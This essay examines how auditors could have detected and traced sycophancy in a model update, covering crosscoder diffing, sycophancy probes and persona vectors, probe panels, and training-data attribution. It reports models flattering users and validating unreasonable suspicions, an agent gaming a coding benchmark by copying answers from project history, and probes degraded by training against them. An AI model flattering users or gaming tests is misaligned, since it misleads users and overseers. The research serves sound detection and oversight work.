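A value of 0.5 means the feature is equally strong in both models, and a value of 1 means it exists only in HH. The auditor reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what it represents. To test the guess, the auditor can steer the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations while it writes, then check whether the replies change as expected.

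### Features that only look exclusive

A value of 1 can be an artefact of training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a crosscoder has a single feature with a strength of 1, and λ is 0.4. The loss is then lowest when each direction is 0.2 shorter than its true length, or zero if its true length is below 0.2. A feature for praise with a true length of 1 in HH and 0.15 in GG would get lengths of 0.8 and 0. Praise would then appear to be new in HH, although GG had it too.

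The other arises because the penalty is no lower for shared features. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model receives the same penalty as two separate features that each have a length of 1 in only one model. The crosscoder can therefore represent a concept that both models have as an HH feature and a different combination of GG features, and the auditor will see a feature exclusive to HH.

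Minder and colleagues devised a check for both problems. They calculate how much of a supposedly exclusive feature would best help reconstruct the other model's activations. This should be close to zero if the feature really is exclusive. They tried the check on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. An ordinary crosscoder had found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version, but many of them failed. A crosscoder that replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features largely avoided both problems. Its exclusive features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

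The size of the dictionary also matters. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues noticed that exclusive features tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, summarise the results, in which exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones. A toy model with 700 known concepts and a dictionary of 1,024 features reproduced this difference in frequency, but it disappeared with 450 concepts and 4,096 features.

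This is likely because features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for two models at once, so an exclusive feature is worth keeping in a small dictionary only if it activates more often. Changing the loss formula had an even larger effect. When the researchers measured the length of the two directions jointly instead of adding the two lengths, they found no exclusive features. If an auditor reported that HH had 500 new features, that number would therefore depend partly on the choice of loss.

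Training can also rotate a feature's direction without changing what it represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that current dictionary methods can't tell a rotated feature from a new one, and recommends treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

For HH and GG, even a perfect list of exclusive features might leave out the important one. GG was already sycophantic, so the April update probably strengthened existing features. If the feature for praise had a true length of 0.7 in GG and 1 in HH, Δ would be 0.65. Minder and colleagues count values of 0.9 or more as exclusive and values between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, so this feature would fall into neither group. The auditor would have to examine features that only got stronger, and there may be many more of these than exclusive features.

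### What diffing has found in released models

Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare models from different companies. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so the features in that part can belong only to that model. In a toy experiment with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false alarms. They consider the extra false alarms worth accepting in a safety audit because an auditor can test and discard them.

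Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. They also found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, that controls whether the model refuses requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing but mostly made up the text it was supposed to reproduce.

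To validate these features, they steered the models and had a judge rate the replies. Strengthening the Qwen feature made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Party, while the same test had almost no effect on Llama. They also trained a separate translation between the two models' activations and checked whether a feature's effect carried over to the other model. The effects of the main features did not carry over, which supports the claim that those features were exclusive to one model.

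The results varied from run to run. The Party feature appeared in all five crosscoders trained on this pair, the American feature in four, and some narrower features about China in only two or three. Most features in the exclusive sections didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, says a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features and calls the method "not a silver bullet".

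Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a direction for sycophancy in Llama, which they had obtained by another method, with all 131,072 features in their crosscoder. The closest match had a cosine similarity of 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. This suited their purpose, because they wanted a direction that the crosscoder didn't already contain. But it also suggests that sycophancy may not show up in a crosscoder as a single feature that an auditor could notice, which is discouraging for an audit of HH.

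*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applied the same idea to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. The paper's tool, also called Hodoscope, uses a language model to summarise each action and places similar summaries near each other on a map. It then highlights areas where one group of agents is more active than the others. A person looks at a few actions from each area and decides whether anything is wrong.

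On Commit0, a coding benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, the map showed a cluster of actions in which MiniMax-M2.5 looked through the project's history and copied the original code. The benchmark's maintainers removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. This is unusually good validation because the maintainers removed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

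The researchers also used Hodoscope to find exploits that were already known on two other benchmarks. In simulated reviews of all three cases, a reviewer following its suggested order would have reached the first confirmed exploit after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions respectively, compared with 6, 91 and 29 in random order.

Commit0 is the closest case to what an audit of HH would have required, because diffing revealed a behaviour in released models that no one had yet reported. Still, agents had already copied answers from project histories on SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, so only the instance on Commit0 was new. Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about the copyright feature beforehand either, but OpenAI may well have trained those refusals deliberately. The extra tables in Gemini were undocumented and harmless. An auditor of HH would have been looking for a change in how the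 model treats users, which is harder to recognise as a fault than copied code.

### What a comparison of GG and HH would list

An auditor without the weights would have needed replies from both versions to about 1,500 prompts, and would have had only a few days to collect them from the update. The auditor would also have needed to collect the earlier version's replies before 24 April, because after the rollback that version might have been running with the edited system prompt.

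We can only guess at the resulting list, but the complaints from users and staff suggest these entries:

- HH praises users and their ideas more.
- HH validates feelings and suspicions more, including unreasonable ones.
- HH offers more often to continue the conversation.
- HH solves problems in science, mathematics and coding differently.
- HH knows about more recent events.
- With memory on, HH uses what it has saved about the user differently.

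The first three would give OpenAI's reviewers a written finding with a frequency, whereas the expert testers had reported only a feeling that something was off. If the auditor had kept the system prompt the same and switched memory off, the reviewers could also use the list to attribute the change to the new weights, which is the second level of the scale.

Someone would still have to recognise the problem. A language model might describe flattery as "a warmer and more encouraging tone", which sounds like an improvement. Kempf and colleagues told their raters to mark down purely stylistic differences unless they clearly had an impact, so a claim worded that way could rank near the bottom of the list. Zhong and colleagues saw a related failure when they showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's history. The model described this as routine, and identified it as cheating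 only after they gave it a report describing the issue.

A crosscoder would face a different difficulty, because both models have to read the same text. GG and HH could probably recognise flattery equally well in a finished reply. The difference is more likely to appear at the end of the user's message, just before the model starts its answer, so the auditor should record activations there. GG and HH are also much more alike than Llama and Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in early trials their method struggled to isolate features when they compared a model with its own fine-tuned version.

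### Why the list would not include the reward

Like the other outside tests, a comparison of replies can't show which kind of feedback or training produced the praise, because HH would get the same entry about praise in every case.

Activations contain more information than replies, since two models can write the same replies for different internal reasons. A feature that responded to signs that a user was about to approve of an answer would be suggestive, but any training that rewards approval could produce such a feature, and the activations don't show which reward shaped them. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claims about where their features come from.

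The April update also brought fresher data, better coding and adjustments to memory, so a crosscoder would return features for each of these mixed in with any for flattery. Some would be easy to explain, such as a feature for an event in early 2025, which almost certainly comes from fresher data. A feature for praise would be harder to explain, because user feedback, memory and fresher data could each have contributed to it, and the list of features would not show which of them did.

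Barez and colleagues describe a way to remove some of this clutter. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the old model, then continue training it on the old model with new data, on the new model with old data, and on the new model with new data. Features that appear only in the last combination probably come from the fine-tuning. This would help separate features that reflect unfamiliar text from those that reflect a change in the model. The method couldn't separate two changes that OpenAI made to the model at the same time.

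### Checkpoints with one change each

To separate the effects of the thumbs reward and the memory change, the auditor needs other models to compare. The simplest useful set is four checkpoints that are identical except that one has both changes, one has neither, and the other two have one each. The table reuses the invented numbers from the earlier example, with the memory change as the second source of pressure towards agreement. Each entry shows how often that checkpoint agrees with a user's false belief.

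| | Without the memory change | With the memory change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the thumbs reward | 13.6% | 22.3% |
| With the thumbs reward | 22.3% | 34.4% |

In the example, the thumbs reward multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.8 both with and without the memory change. This adds 8.7 percentage points without the memory change and 12.1 points with it, because the starting rate is higher with it. The two changes therefore do not reinforce each other in the example, even though the percentage-point increase is larger when they are combined. An auditor should compare odds before concluding that OpenAI's actual changes reinforced each other.

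The auditor also has to decide whether the four checkpoints should include the rest of the update, such as the fresher data. If all four do, the bottom-right one is HH itself, and engineers need to train only three more. If none do, the auditor measures the effect of the two changes on GG's recipe, which could differ from their effect when combined with the other changes.

Barez and colleagues describe the general form of this experiment, which they call a forked run. Researchers start several training runs from the same checkpoint, vary one factor and compare the results. Repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much of a difference comes from random variation between runs. With only one run per condition, a gap of a few points between checkpoints might be due to that variation alone.

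These four checkpoints still wouldn't test OpenAI's central claim, that the changes weakened the primary reward signal. Adding a thumbs reward introduces users' preferences and also reduces the primary signal's share of the total reward. A fifth checkpoint could separate these effects by replacing the thumbs reward with a signal of the same weight that scores agreement and correction equally. If that model were as sycophantic as the one trained on thumbs, the primary signal's smaller share would be enough to explain the increase in sycophancy. If it were clearly less sycophantic, users' preferences must have contributed.

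OpenAI may already have had some of these models, since it says it tests changes individually before combining them. If it trained a separate model for each test and kept it, these single-change checkpoints would fill two of the four cells. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did either.

Each comparison in the table is an ablation, and the evidence about the cause comes from the retraining. Someone who already suspects sycophancy can test for it with less work by running a benchmark on the four checkpoints than by diffing them. Diffing is useful when nobody knows what to measure. Comparing the top-left checkpoint with the one below it would list everything the thumbs reward had changed, without differences caused by memory or fresher data. The list might include effects that no sycophancy benchmark covers, such as more offers to continue the conversation. OpenAI could have done this for each change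 before combining them, when its other tests showed only that the change looked beneficial.

A crosscoder could also show whether the thumbs reward and the memory change strengthened the same features. If they did, that would help explain how two changes that looked harmless separately could produce an obvious problem together. Measuring the sycophancy rate of each checkpoint can't explain this. Researchers can also use differences in activations to rank training examples, but they need the training data as well as the models.

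## Probing the model's activations for sycophancy

A probe measures a concept that the auditor has already chosen. An auditor who suspects that HH is more sycophantic than GG can find a direction for sycophancy in the model's activations, check that it works, and see whether HH's activations lie further along it than GG's. This requires access to the weights, so only OpenAI could have done it in April 2025. Outsiders could have run saved HH replies through an open model and probed that model, but this would have measured the text of the replies, not HH's activations.

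### Building the direction

The auditor records activations at one layer for a set of sycophantic responses and a set of non-sycophantic ones. The direction, v, is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activation (sycophantic) − average activation (non-sycophantic)

To score a new response x, the auditor projects its activation onto that direction:

s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v / ‖v‖

Here a(x) is the activation averaged over the response, μ is the average activation for a reference set of texts, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A higher score means the response is further towards the sycophantic side. The auditor can also use the same two sets to train a linear classifier, which learns how much weight to give each number in the activation.

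Yang and colleagues built their direction from 450 questions in the Perez opinion sets. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer that agreed with the user and once with the answer that didn't. The two versions differed only in the final letter, A or B, and A was the agreeing answer exactly half the time, so the direction couldn't simply encode a preference for one letter. But the direction covers only agreement with opinions, which was a small part of what people complained about in HH.

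Researchers compute persona vectors from responses that the model writes itself. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in July 2025, three months after the rollback, and sycophancy was one of the traits they studied. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* and adapt it to models without post-training. The model answers twenty questions under an instruction that brings out the trait, and again under an opposite instruction that suppresses it. Each instruction has five wordings, which gives 100 responses per persona. A judge model scores every response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fall short on either. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations over the remaining responses.

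### Checking that it works

A direction in a model's activations can separate the examples used to find it but fail on new ones. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will drop a correct answer when the user objects. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a pilot with 52 examples, the probe reached 0.81 on the data used to fit it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the fitting. Each activation had 1,536 dimensions, enough for a probe to fit almost any labelling of so few examples. With more data, the best result on held-out questions was only 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other. The same method detected perfectly whether a prompt contained an objection, so a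 fault in the code did not cause the poor results.

Other researchers have had much better results, partly because they read the activations at a different moment. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, probed the model after it finished its reply, while Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, probed it before the reply began.

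| Study | What the probe identifies | When it reads the activations | AUC on held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baez and colleagues | Whether the model gave in to the user | After the reply | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Buchan | Whether the model will agree with the user | Before the reply | 0.72 to 0.81 |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Whether the model will drop a correct answer | Before the reply | 0.55 to 0.58 |

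The models and tasks also differ, and Aamir and Bin Adil's models were the smallest, so timing may not explain the whole gap. But a probe applied to a finished reply may only be detecting sycophantic text, which a judge model can do without access to the weights. A probe that worked before the model replied would be more useful for an audit of HH.

The next check is to steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations, which Yang and colleagues did on 20 open-ended prompts. The judge's sycophancy score rose from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the score in all three models, though with so few prompts only OLMo 3's drop was clearly larger than the noise.

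Even when steering works, the direction may represent something broader than sycophancy. Buchan steered Llama 3 8B away from agreement and tested both sides of each topic. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had endorsed whichever side the user took, but it also fell by 14% on true statements that the model had accepted about as often, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would not have revealed this side effect.

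Steering along quite different directions can also have a similar effect. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles such as "Skeptic" and "Judge", which were not built from examples of sycophancy. The best role vector reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built to target it in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen, despite pointing in a rather different direction. An auditor who reduced HH's flattery by steering along a direction would have shown that the direction can influence flattery, but not that the April update had changed the model along it.

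### One direction or several

OpenAI's description of HH covered flattery, validating doubts and encouraging anger. A single probe would be enough to detect all three only if the model represented them in much the same way, and recent work suggests that models often represent them differently.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B's early layers, the activation directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 this had fallen to 0.07. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Steering towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, and changed the other two behaviours by about 1 point at most. The researchers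 had inserted the praise into the responses, so flattery that a model produces naturally may be harder to isolate.

These results also explain why a general sycophancy vector can work. If its examples mix praise with agreement, the average difference between the two sets will overlap with both directions. But the Perez sets contain no examples of praise, so a probe built only from them could easily miss a model that had become more flattering without agreeing with users more.

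Detecting agreement alone may require more than one probe. Baez and colleagues trained one probe on users' false factual claims and another on users' opinions, then tested each on the other's examples. The probes transferred well in Gemma 3 12B, with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.91, but in Llama 3.1 8B the AUCs were only 0.70 and 0.61. A probe trained on both kinds of example worked well in both models, so auditors should include every kind of sycophancy they care about in the training data and report the results for each separately. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether probes would transfer in GPT-4o as they did in Gemma or as they did in Llama.

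Emotional validation is the least settled case, and Vennemeyer and colleagues left it out of their experiments. The closest evidence comes from *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026), which prompted Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A judge reading only the replies identified the condition 58% of the time, whereas probes separated the three kinds perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes might have been detecting the different system prompts, so the researchers removed these and relied on the situation alone, and the probes still scored 97%. But agreeing warmly isn't the same as endorsing someone's suspicions. For HH, an auditor would need examples of that endorsement and a check that the probe doesn't also react to ordinary sympathy.

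### Comparing GG and HH

Yang and colleagues caution that their scores can't be compared between checkpoints, because training can change the scale of the activations as well as the behaviour. A difference in average s(x) between two versions' replies to the same prompts may therefore not reflect a difference in behaviour.

One solution is to run a fixed set of sycophantic and plain replies through both versions and use their scores as reference points. In an invented example, the plain replies score 2 in GG, the sycophantic ones 6 and GG's own replies 3, which is a quarter of the way from the plain score to the sycophantic one. In HH, the plain replies score 3, the sycophantic ones 9 and HH's own replies 4.5. The raw score for the model's own replies has risen by half, but it is still a quarter of the way between the reference points. The auditor should also rebuild the direction in HH,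 in case training has rotated it.

Rotation of the sycophancy vector probably wouldn't have been a serious problem between two versions released a month apart. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pre-training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the corresponding vectors from the end of pre-training, but early vectors could still steer the finished assistant.

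Persona vectors have an established use in monitoring fine-tuning, which is what an audit of HH would need. Auditors would have to read the model's normal activations, because the strength of the steering effect can be misleading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering OLMo 3 towards sycophancy had less effect after preference training. Yet Yang and colleagues found that this training slightly raised OLMo 3's scores on all three of their sycophancy benchmarks, so a model may be harder to steer towards sycophancy because it is already more sycophantic.

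### A standing panel of probes

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. It could have confirmed a suspected rise in sycophancy in HH, but it would not have discovered the problem unaided, as comparing model replies might have. Arguably, OpenAI didn't need to discover sycophancy, since its staff had been discussing it for some time. They could have run a fixed set of probes on every candidate model to check for sycophancy, deception, hostility and other known faults.

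The technique was already available, since Rimsky and colleagues had steered Llama 2 along a sycophancy direction in 2024. Running a panel of probes on every reply in the A/B test would have taken little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. OpenAI describes its launch decision as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and a measured rise in flattery would have been harder to dismiss than those flags.

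A company that thinks to include sycophancy in a panel of probes could also test for it with an ordinary evaluation. Anthropic's sycophancy evaluation had existed since 2022, and it measures behaviour directly. The panel's advantage would be that it could cover private conversations and unusual prompts that no benchmark includes. Users noticed HH's flattery within a day or two, so a well-tested probe for praise would probably have detected it too, though a probe for agreement with opinions might not have.

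False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If each of k independent probes wrongly flags a harmless update with probability f, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 20 probes that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless update is 64%. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, so it could have expected roughly three false alarms even if all five were harmless. If one update in ten had a serious fault and the probes always caught it, only about one alarm in seven would be genuine. These rates are illustrative, and overlapping probes would raise fewer separate alarms. But staff who had investigated several false alarms might have discounted the next one, much as OpenAI discounted its testers' unease.

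Cutting each probe's false-alarm rate to 0.25% would lower the panel's to about 5%, but the stricter threshold would miss smaller changes. It would also be hard to set, because an update meant to change the model's personality should move some of the readings, and with thousands of replies even a trivial shift is statistically significant. OpenAI would have had to compare HH's shift with those of earlier updates. With four earlier updates, HH would have had the largest shift one time in five by chance alone. A panel that compared each version only with the previous one could also miss a gradual build-up, so OpenAI would have needed an older reference version as well.

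Using the panel to choose between candidates could weaken it further. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that training a model directly against a probe's score could badly degrade that probe, although a newly fitted one usually recovered the concept. Picking the candidate with the lowest reading is milder, but it still favours versions whose sycophancy the probe underestimates.

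### Representing a wish for approval and acting on it

Suppose a user writes that they have spent two years on a novel and hope it's good. A model needs to represent the user's wish for approval even to give honest criticism kindly. A probe for that wish could therefore give the same reading in GG and HH, even though the wish determines the verdict on the novel only in HH.

Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model encodes from what it relies on. They trained language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on preference data that would otherwise have made them sycophantic, and penalized them for relying on the concept of sycophancy when ranking responses. The models became less sycophantic, but a refitted linear probe could still detect the concept in their activations.

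To find out whether HH acted on the user's wish, an auditor could remove the direction representing that wish from HH's activations and see whether the praise decreased. If it did, HH was probably relying on the direction, but if nothing changed, the result would be ambiguous. Jain and colleagues could induce approval-seeking agreement in Gemma 2 by adding a few directions to its activations, recovering 98% of the effect, but removing the same directions barely changed the model's output. They attribute this to the same information being available elsewhere in the network.

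Even a clear result wouldn't identify thumbs-up clicks as the source of the sycophancy. Persona vectors appear long before post-training, so finding a sycophancy direction in HH shows nothing about what OpenAI added in April. Several kinds of training could have raised the reading, just as they could have changed HH's replies. If removing the user's wish for approval stopped the praise, the auditor would know that HH was responding to that wish, but not what training had caused it to do so.

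A probe built from real thumbs data has the same weakness. OpenAI could take the average difference in activations between responses users rated up and those they rated down, then check whether HH's replies had moved in that direction. They probably had, because people tend to like praise, but any training that made the model more flattering would move its replies the same way. Applying the probe to the training examples instead of the finished model would at least show which examples contained the behaviour.

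## Tracing the behaviour to feedback data and reward models

Outside tests, diffing and probes all examine a finished model, and many training recipes can produce the same finished model. Data attribution examines the training data. An auditor ranks the training examples by how much each seems to have contributed to the sycophancy, then retrains the model without the highest-ranked ones. If the sycophancy falls by more than it does after removing random examples, the highest-ranked ones helped cause it. Unlike the earlier procedures, data attribution could have identified the published cause, because its result depends on whether the flattery came from users' clicks, paid raters' choices or written examples.

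Attribution also requires far more access. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the open OLMo models, researchers who traced behaviours in OLMo 3 needed its preference data, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and evaluations. For HH, an auditor would also need the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the conversations they belong to, and the reward models. OpenAI has published none of this, so all the evidence comes from open models. Attribution worked well on a safety problem in OLMo 2 but failed on sycophancy in OLMo 3, the case that more closely matches HH.

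### Matching a behaviour to training examples

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced behaviours to the data used in direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, each training example is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. There is no separate reward model. The method has four steps:

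1. Choose test prompts on which the model's behaviour changed during training. Run the old reply and the new reply through the old checkpoint, average the activations over each reply, and subtract old from new. The average of these differences over all the test prompts is the behaviour vector, b.
2. For each training pair, run both responses through the same checkpoint and subtract the rejected response's average activation from the preferred one's. This gives the pair's vector, d.
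3. Score each pair by the cosine similarity of the two vectors.
4. Remove the highest-scoring pairs, or switch their labels so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one, and retrain from the old checkpoint.

The score in step 3 is:

score = b · d / (‖b‖ ‖d‖)

Training on a pair with a score near 1 pushes the model in the direction it moved, and training on a pair with a negative score pushes it the other way. A high score doesn't establish a cause, since a flattering reply and a pirate story might match only because both are exuberant, so the causal evidence comes from retraining.

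To use this on HH, OpenAI's staff would use the version of HH from just before reinforcement learning as the old checkpoint. That version probably isn't GG, because each update involved new post-training. The behaviour vector would then cover everything reinforcement learning added to HH, including changes it had also made to GG. To isolate the April increase, they would have to compute a vector for GG in the same way and compare the two vectors.

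### The success on OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which Ai2 had trained with DPO on 378,341 pairs of responses. Twenty language models had written the responses, and GPT-4o had graded them. After this training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Because nobody had planted this behaviour, it is a more realistic test than a behaviour created by deliberately poisoning a dataset.

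The researchers built the behaviour vector from 150 prompts that triggered the problem. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for crude or harmful content, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a plainer account from the interpretability company where Aranguri works, describes a prompt asking for a poem that mocked a public figure's looks. The grading had apparently favoured the wrong response in many of these pairs.

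They then retrained the model and measured how often it complied across 100 replies to each of 120 prompts. With the data unchanged, it complied 7.6% of the time.

| How they ranked the pairs | Cost of ranking | Rate with 3,000 removed | Rate with 12,000 removed | Rate with 30,000 removed | Rate with 30,000 switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradient-based method | $320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
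| Language model rating toxicity | $500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activation-based method | $30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected with the activation-based ranking cut harmful compliance by 63%, and switching their labels cut it by 78%. The gradient-based method estimates how much training on each pair would push the model towards the harmful replies. The $30 excludes the cost of building the behaviour vector, for which the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and many replies to each.

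The activation-based method's lead is smaller than those percentages suggest. Removing only 3,000 pairs chosen by toxicity ratings more than halved harmful compliance, so the ratings would be the better choice for a company that wanted to keep its data. Switching 30,000 random pairs also reduced harmful compliance by about a third, so good ranking does not account for all of the 78%. Switching that many pairs lowered the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by about four points whichever ranking the researchers used, while removing them had no clear effect. Results for the three models trained after random removals ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so a half-point difference between two methods could easily come from the retraining itself.

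Xiao and Aranguri also looked for behaviours without choosing them in advance. They compared random test prompts with random training pairs and grouped the ones with similar patterns of scores. Some groups corresponded to bold headings or longer replies to greetings, and one to compliance with harmful requests. Goodfire doesn't claim that this search alone would have identified the role of the formatting instructions. On HH, the search might have produced a group for the simpler pattern of praise.

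### The failure on OLMo 3

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same approach on sycophancy. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that OLMo 3 7B answered correctly and objected to each answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it, and the later reinforcement learning barely changed that rate.

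Little in the preference data appeared to explain the sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs contained multi-turn conversations. The user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which showed the model wrongly giving in. A judge model found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred just 10.6% of the time. Anyone checking this data for signs of sycophancy would have concluded that it discouraged the behaviour.

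Blank and colleagues trace the increase to the models that wrote the responses. In about half the pairs, whatever the prompt, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. Training on these pairs makes a model write more like the large one and less like the small one. It apparently also picks up the large model's tendency to give in, even when the training prompts have nothing to do with objections.

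They tested this by training 15 models on responses from different pairs of writer models. The log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates, ln(s₁/s₂), explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates, where s₁ is the rate of the writer whose responses were preferred and s₂ is the rate of the other writer. When Qwen's labels were reversed, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time.

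The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because preferring a much worse writer changes far more than sycophancy. The model's accuracy on the full set of exam questions also fell, from about 57% to 39%. The OLMo 2 results offer a cleaner comparison, since the smaller writer was the more sycophantic one. Preferring its responses produced a sycophancy rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% when the larger writer's responses were preferred. The gap is modest, but it suggests that the writers' sycophancy mattered and not just their size.

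The 20-point rise also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after it. The two Qwen models also gave in at similar rates on those prompts, 54% for the large one and 59% for the small one. OLMo 3's rate had little room to rise, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training added so little sycophancy to that model.

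Blank and colleagues then ranked the pairs by activation and removed up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000, but this didn't reduce the sycophancy. They had computed the behaviour vector from two checkpoints, using the new model's activations for the new replies, a method Xiao and Aranguri had found to work less well. But a better vector probably wouldn't have helped. Training on 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models produced the full effect, while training on 10,000 produced almost none of it. If every pair contributes a little and the dataset contains far more pairs than training needs, removing a small set won't help, however the pairs are ranked.

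Fel and colleagues, at Goodfire, repeated the test with a vector built only from the checkpoint before DPO. Their judge model flagged less than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and more of the flagged responses were rejected than preferred. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs produced a small but statistically significant drop. The pattern of words in the data that most activated the vector was hard to distinguish from a random vector's. The way Blank and colleagues built their vector therefore probably did not cause the failure.

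### Preventing sycophancy without locating it

Although Fel and colleagues couldn't find the sycophancy in the data, their penalty for relying on the concept largely kept the model from learning it. DPO increases the margin by which the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one, and the penalty grows with the effect of a sycophancy direction on this margin:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of (effect of the sycophancy direction on the margin)²

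With a suitable λ, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed about as sycophantic as it was before DPO and kept nearly all of the benchmark gains. Filtering the data, subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, and prompting the model to be sycophantic during training did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but also makes the model learn less from DPO.

OpenAI could have tried something similar on HH without knowing whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had caused the sycophancy. Even if the penalty had worked, OpenAI would have learned little about the cause, because the penalty blocks reliance on sycophancy regardless of which examples encourage it. The method also requires someone to suspect sycophancy before training starts.

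### How far the failure generalises

Filtering also works poorly on supervised fine-tuning data, which matters for the theory that HH learned flattery by imitation. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an OLMo 3 checkpoint on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, activation differences, a gradient-based method and a judge model. For most behaviours, removing the top 10% worked no better than removing a random 10%, with refusal of harmful requests the one clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such wording just as often after the filtering.

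The tools worked in a test where the researchers had planted the bad data. The training data mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and the model trained on it gave harmful answers on other topics 18.7% of the time. A judge model found 97% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it flagged cut that rate to zero. A probe found 76%, and removing those it flagged cut the rate to 2.7%.

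Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model several versions of an assistant character, and that fine-tuning on almost any chat data brings out the whole character. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, though validation of feelings was less prominent. If praise is part of such a character, an auditor could remove every flattering example from HH's data and see no less flattery, even though the fine-tuning had caused it. The experiments used only about 1% of the original fine-tuning data and trained only a small set of added weights, so a full-scale run might turn out differently.

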